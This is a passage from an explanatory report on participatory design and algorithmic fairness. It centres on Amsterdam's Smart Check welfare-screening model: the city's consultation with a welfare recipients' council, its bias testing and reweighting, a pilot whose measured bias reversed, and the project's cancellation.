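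People who don't fully understand the formula could still judge its results. The lender could show them a few applicants whose outcomes depend on which rule is used, and ask which outcome seems right. If their judgements about these cases conflict with the metric they chose, an analyst could point this out and let them decide which to change.

### Consultation without power

Equal votes matter little if the group has no say over anything important. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods:

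| Feature of the project | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| People helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| The researchers returned to the same people more than once | 18 |
| People had a say in the model, such as the facts it used or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Members of the community took part throughout | 3 |
| People could rule out using AI | 0 |

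The review concludes that most projects consulted people instead of letting them make decisions. The zero in the last row may partly reflect which papers the review included. It covered only papers that described the design of an AI system, and a system that a community rejected at the outset would probably not have led to such a paper. People do sometimes stop a project, as the parents and teachers in St Paul did, but they may have to organise against it.

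*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the review, describes how much power project leaders hold even when they want to share it. They often decide who counts as affected, what role each person plays and whether the group has to agree. The projects described above fit this pattern. EARN's researchers chose the eight metrics and required unanimity. In the admissions study, the group usually followed the majority, but the facilitator could break a tie to save time.

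Project leaders also use stand-ins for affected people. In the reviewed projects, teachers imagined what children would want, actors played patients, and technology workers spoke for others with similar backgrounds. Kiva's employees had a similar role. Stand-ins can point out obvious problems with little effort, but they can't agree to anything on another person's behalf. Project leaders who use them should say so, and shouldn't claim that borrowers or patients support the result.

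Laws can also limit what is open to discussion. Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed worked with public agencies that were legally required to use risk assessment tools, so affected people could discuss only how the agency would use such a tool, not whether it should. Verheyden and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and argue that a confident user who hasn't understood the metrics does not provide it. But oversight is different from consultation, since an employer's own staff could oversee a hiring system without asking job-seekers which kind of unfairness concerns them most.

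### Is a little participation better than none?

In interviews for the review, researchers who run these projects defended their approach on practical grounds, citing short deadlines, uncertain funding and managers with other priorities. One said that full participation would mean bringing someone into the office to make every decision, which would leave that person with no life of their own. Another pointed out that volunteers can't vote on a hundred allocations a day. Partial participation may be all that a project can manage, and one interviewee argued that even two hours of it is "better than nothing".

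The review rejects this as a general rule. Participation can do harm if it takes up people's time for someone else's benefit, strengthens those who already have power, or gives an organisation an excuse to avoid a more serious process. A lender could hold one workshop, ignore what it heard and advertise that applicants had helped design its system. Applicants might have been better off without the workshop, since a regulator would have had less reason to assume they approved of the system.

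However, the review leaves room for projects that keep control of the final decision. It asks organisers to decide how much authority participants will have, and recommends designing the process with them. Participants' authority is a more useful standard than the hours they spend, because a process can be binding or merely advisory whatever its length. EARN took about two hours of each person's time, but it would have given the teams real power over the choice of metric if a lender had promised beforehand to adopt whatever they agreed.

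The lender might reasonably refuse to promise that much before knowing what the choice would cost. It could instead state the largest loss it would accept, let the group choose any criterion within that limit, and publish its reasons if it later departs from the choice. The group should also be able to challenge the limit, because otherwise the lender could set it so low that only the current system would qualify.

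If the lender then offers a fairness guarantee, an independent analyst can check that the formula in the safety test matches what the group agreed. Participants would not have to follow the proof, but they would need a say in who checks it and the right to reopen the agreement if the rule harms people in a way nobody foresaw.

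## What happened when Amsterdam took a bias-tested model to welfare recipients?

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted a council that represented people on benefits, and continued the project after the council advised it to stop. It tested Smart Check for bias and corrected the model, but nobody proved a fairness guarantee for it.

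The most detailed evidence is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The reporters had to trust these totals, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

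### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

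Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

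The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid facts, such as postcodes, that can indirectly reveal ethnicity. Amsterdam's earlier Fraud Scorecard had counted gender, neighbourhood, education and parenthood as risk factors.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns how much the value of each fact should raise or lower a risk score, then adds up the effects, so staff can see what contributed to a result. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in a public list of government algorithms, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the application needed investigation, a second investigated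 it, and a third decided on the benefit.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which could reflect caseworkers' biases. The records also differed from ordinary applications, because staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

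### What the Participation Council saw and said

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, some of them welfare recipients, advised the city on work and benefits. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website, reports that the Smart Check team gave the council a detailed presentation at the end of 2021. It covered the model's purpose, data and variables, an analysis of its bias, and how the model would affect the way staff worked. Members asked questions and then deliberated on their own.

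One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled wanting to know whether the model would be to her advantage or disadvantage. Two more meetings did not persuade the council, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It had three objections:

- **Discrimination.** Variables such as year of birth treated people as likelier fraudsters because of their age.
- **Privacy.** Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate.
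- **Democratic control.** The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or public control.

The city acted on the first objection. It removed age and other variables that could lead to discrimination, and used fewer variables overall. It also says it took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. The city continued the project, and the council withdrew after six months of involvement. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, and thought there was "too much emotion" on the council about the benefits system.

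The city could reply to the privacy objection that caseworkers already read every application. It could add that the model looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so 3% understates how many people it might have helped. Both arguments concern whether the project's benefits justified the burden on applicants, and the council had considered that question and decided they did not.

The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote. The council of welfare recipients had examined the model more than a year before the city council heard of it, but neither council made the decision to build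 it.

### The metric and the first bias test

City officials chose the fairness metric. They wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they compared false positive shares. A group's false positive share is the number of people the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group who applied. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three alternatives:

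| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The first row corresponds to demographic parity and the third to predictive parity. The model looks biased against Dutch citizens on predictive parity, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure reflected the model's efficiency more than the harm to vulnerable groups.

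The fourth row may matter most to an applicant who has done nothing wrong, and equalizing the city's metric would not have made that row equal for the two groups. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. Suppose the city had lowered the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share. Non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged (13.7 / 40.3), compared with 26% for Dutch applicants in the same position.

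The city's choice did have a practical advantage, because staff can calculate the false positive share by checking only the applications that the model flags. For the fourth measure, they also need to find out how many of the other applicants had done nothing wrong.

In May 2022, two months after the council's advice, the city ran the model on recent applications, and experts checked the ones it flagged. These checks had no consequences for applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

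The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the original model's bias. That model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

### Correcting the model by reweighting

The team then tried reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose a city has records of 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one, and staff judged that 40 of the first group and 60 of the second needed investigation. A standard formula divides the number of records of each kind that there would be if nationality and the staff's judgement were unrelated by the number there actually are:

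| Past cases | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group needed investigation. If people with a non-Western nationality tend to have more addresses on file, a model trained on the original records would treat several addresses as a warning sign partly because they correlate with nationality. The weights remove that part of the signal. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the analysts need it to set the weights.

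Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions as those in the example. Reweighting makes most sense if the difference in past results comes from biased judgements. If the groups really do make errors at different rates, perhaps because the forms are harder for newcomers, reweighting discards accurate information. It also sets no limit on the gap in false positives, so the city had to test the new model to find out whether reweighting had worked.

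On the city's metric, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be false positives. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning saw this as permission to continue.

Reweighting corrected only for nationality, so the gap between men and women remained. The gap in the share of flags that were mistakes grew considerably. Full-time parents who needed no investigation had already been more likely than non-parents to be flagged, and reweighting widened that difference. The city had not looked at parents. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates the case. The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap at once, but they do not rule out narrowing several with a more accurate model.

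Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that equal treatment of migrants overall would not prevent discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He thought the city had used every tool that responsible-AI guidance recommends on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

### The live pilot

In 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city says that it began in April. The measured bias reversed:

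| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | Original model | After reweighting | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

According to the reporters, the model also flagged more applications than the old process and was hardly better at picking those that needed investigation. The city's account is more favourable. Open Research Amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives decreased, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

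Both accounts of the model's performance could be true if they use different measures. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 100 applications, 52 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 120, 60 of them wrongly. The share of wrong flags would fall from 52% to 50%, but eight more people would face a needless investigation, and applicants would care more about that increase.

The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because a gap can be real in the data and still be due to chance. If, for example, the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 160 men and 196 women, the percentage gap would be the same, but such a model would produce a gap at least that large only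 3% of the time. Whether the pilot proved bias therefore depends on the number of people wrongly flagged as well as on the percentages.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, because the training data contained far more problem cases than ordinary applications do. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but a low cut-off does not explain why the errors shifted towards Dutch applicants.

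In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. Members of the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but de Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

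Van der Vliet was not surprised. The city presents the case as a success for participation. Open Research Amsterdam lists Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation, credits the Participation Council with a crucial role in the model's development, and notes that the final decision reflected the council's concerns. The council did change the model, but the city stopped the project more than a year and a half after receiving the council's advice, because the pilot had failed to rule out discrimination.

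### Would a guarantee have helped?

An ordinary bias test caught the bias in the original model before the model affected anyone, so a fairness guarantee was not needed to catch it. The reweighted model is more interesting because it passed its bias test and then went wrong.

Suppose the city had required proof that the false positive shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed by no more than three percentage points. A looser limit would have been of little use, because the original model's gap was only four points. The city would have needed about 9,700 applicants in each group to pass the Hoeffding test described earlier at 95% confidence, even if it had measured no gap. That is about 12 times as many people as the whole pilot covered. The algorithm would almost certainly have returned "No Solution Found", and the city could not have started the pilot without breaking its own rule.

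The approximate test, based on Student's t, would have needed only about 1,000 applicants in each group. The reweighted model might have passed it, and the city would then have had a guarantee to show the Participation Council. That guarantee would have applied to the pilot only if new applicants resembled those in the test data. Records of past investigations would clearly not have met this condition, because caseworkers had selected those people as suspicious. The applications from 2021 and 2022 would have been a better choice, but the pilot took place a year or more later. If the mix of applicants had changed by then, the same reversal could have happened even with a correct proof.

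The city could have included women and men in the guarantee, so that the 14% gap between them counted against the model before the pilot. It could have included parents only if it had thought to check them. De Zwart's smaller groups, such as migrant women in one postcode, would have had too few people for a useful test.

One of the pilot's failures had little to do with fairness between groups, and the city could easily have tested for it. To limit the number of investigations, the city could have required the model to flag no larger a share of applicants than caseworkers did. It could have checked this without knowing which applications contained errors, by running the model on a few months of ordinary applications and counting the scores above 0.56.

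A guarantee also would not have met the standard the city applied at the end. Open Research Amsterdam says that Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. A guarantee with 95% confidence does not provide certainty, and caseworkers would not have met that standard either. The city could instead have asked for evidence that the model was fairer than its caseworkers, as the lender in the earlier example might. But the model completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have provided a comparison.

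The Participation Council objected to the project's purpose, and no proof about false positives could have answered those objections. Members who thought the city was intruding on everyone to find a few irregularities would have objected to a provably fair model too. A proof that the model ignored age would have fully addressed one complaint, but so did removing age. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork that benefits require and officials' distrust of recipients.

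### What the city has done since

The elected city council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024, and the city went back to screening by caseworkers, a process the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision", since many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to caseworkers too. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the Participation Council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

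Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to councillors drafted in 2024, set out a more promising plan. The city would add random checks to the ones it makes when something looks suspicious, and use the results to see whether staff bias plays a role. If staff check only the people they suspect, they learn nothing about errors among everyone else. Random checks would help find those errors and provide much better data for testing any future model. The city does not seem to have published any results. Bodaar has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

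The elected council abolished the Participation Council through Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The proposal to do so was dated about two weeks after the alderman stopped Smart Check, but the timing does not show that the two decisions were connected. Rules from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) bar former members from the new advisory council, so the people who spent months examining Smart Check cannot serve on it. The new council has at most 12 seats, and Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of them for people who use the services or representatives of their organisations.

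In July 2025, the city began using a different kind of algorithm for residents with low incomes. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes software that picks out qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, while staff make the final decision. De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. The new tool is meant to get help to people faster, but they still have to apply for it.
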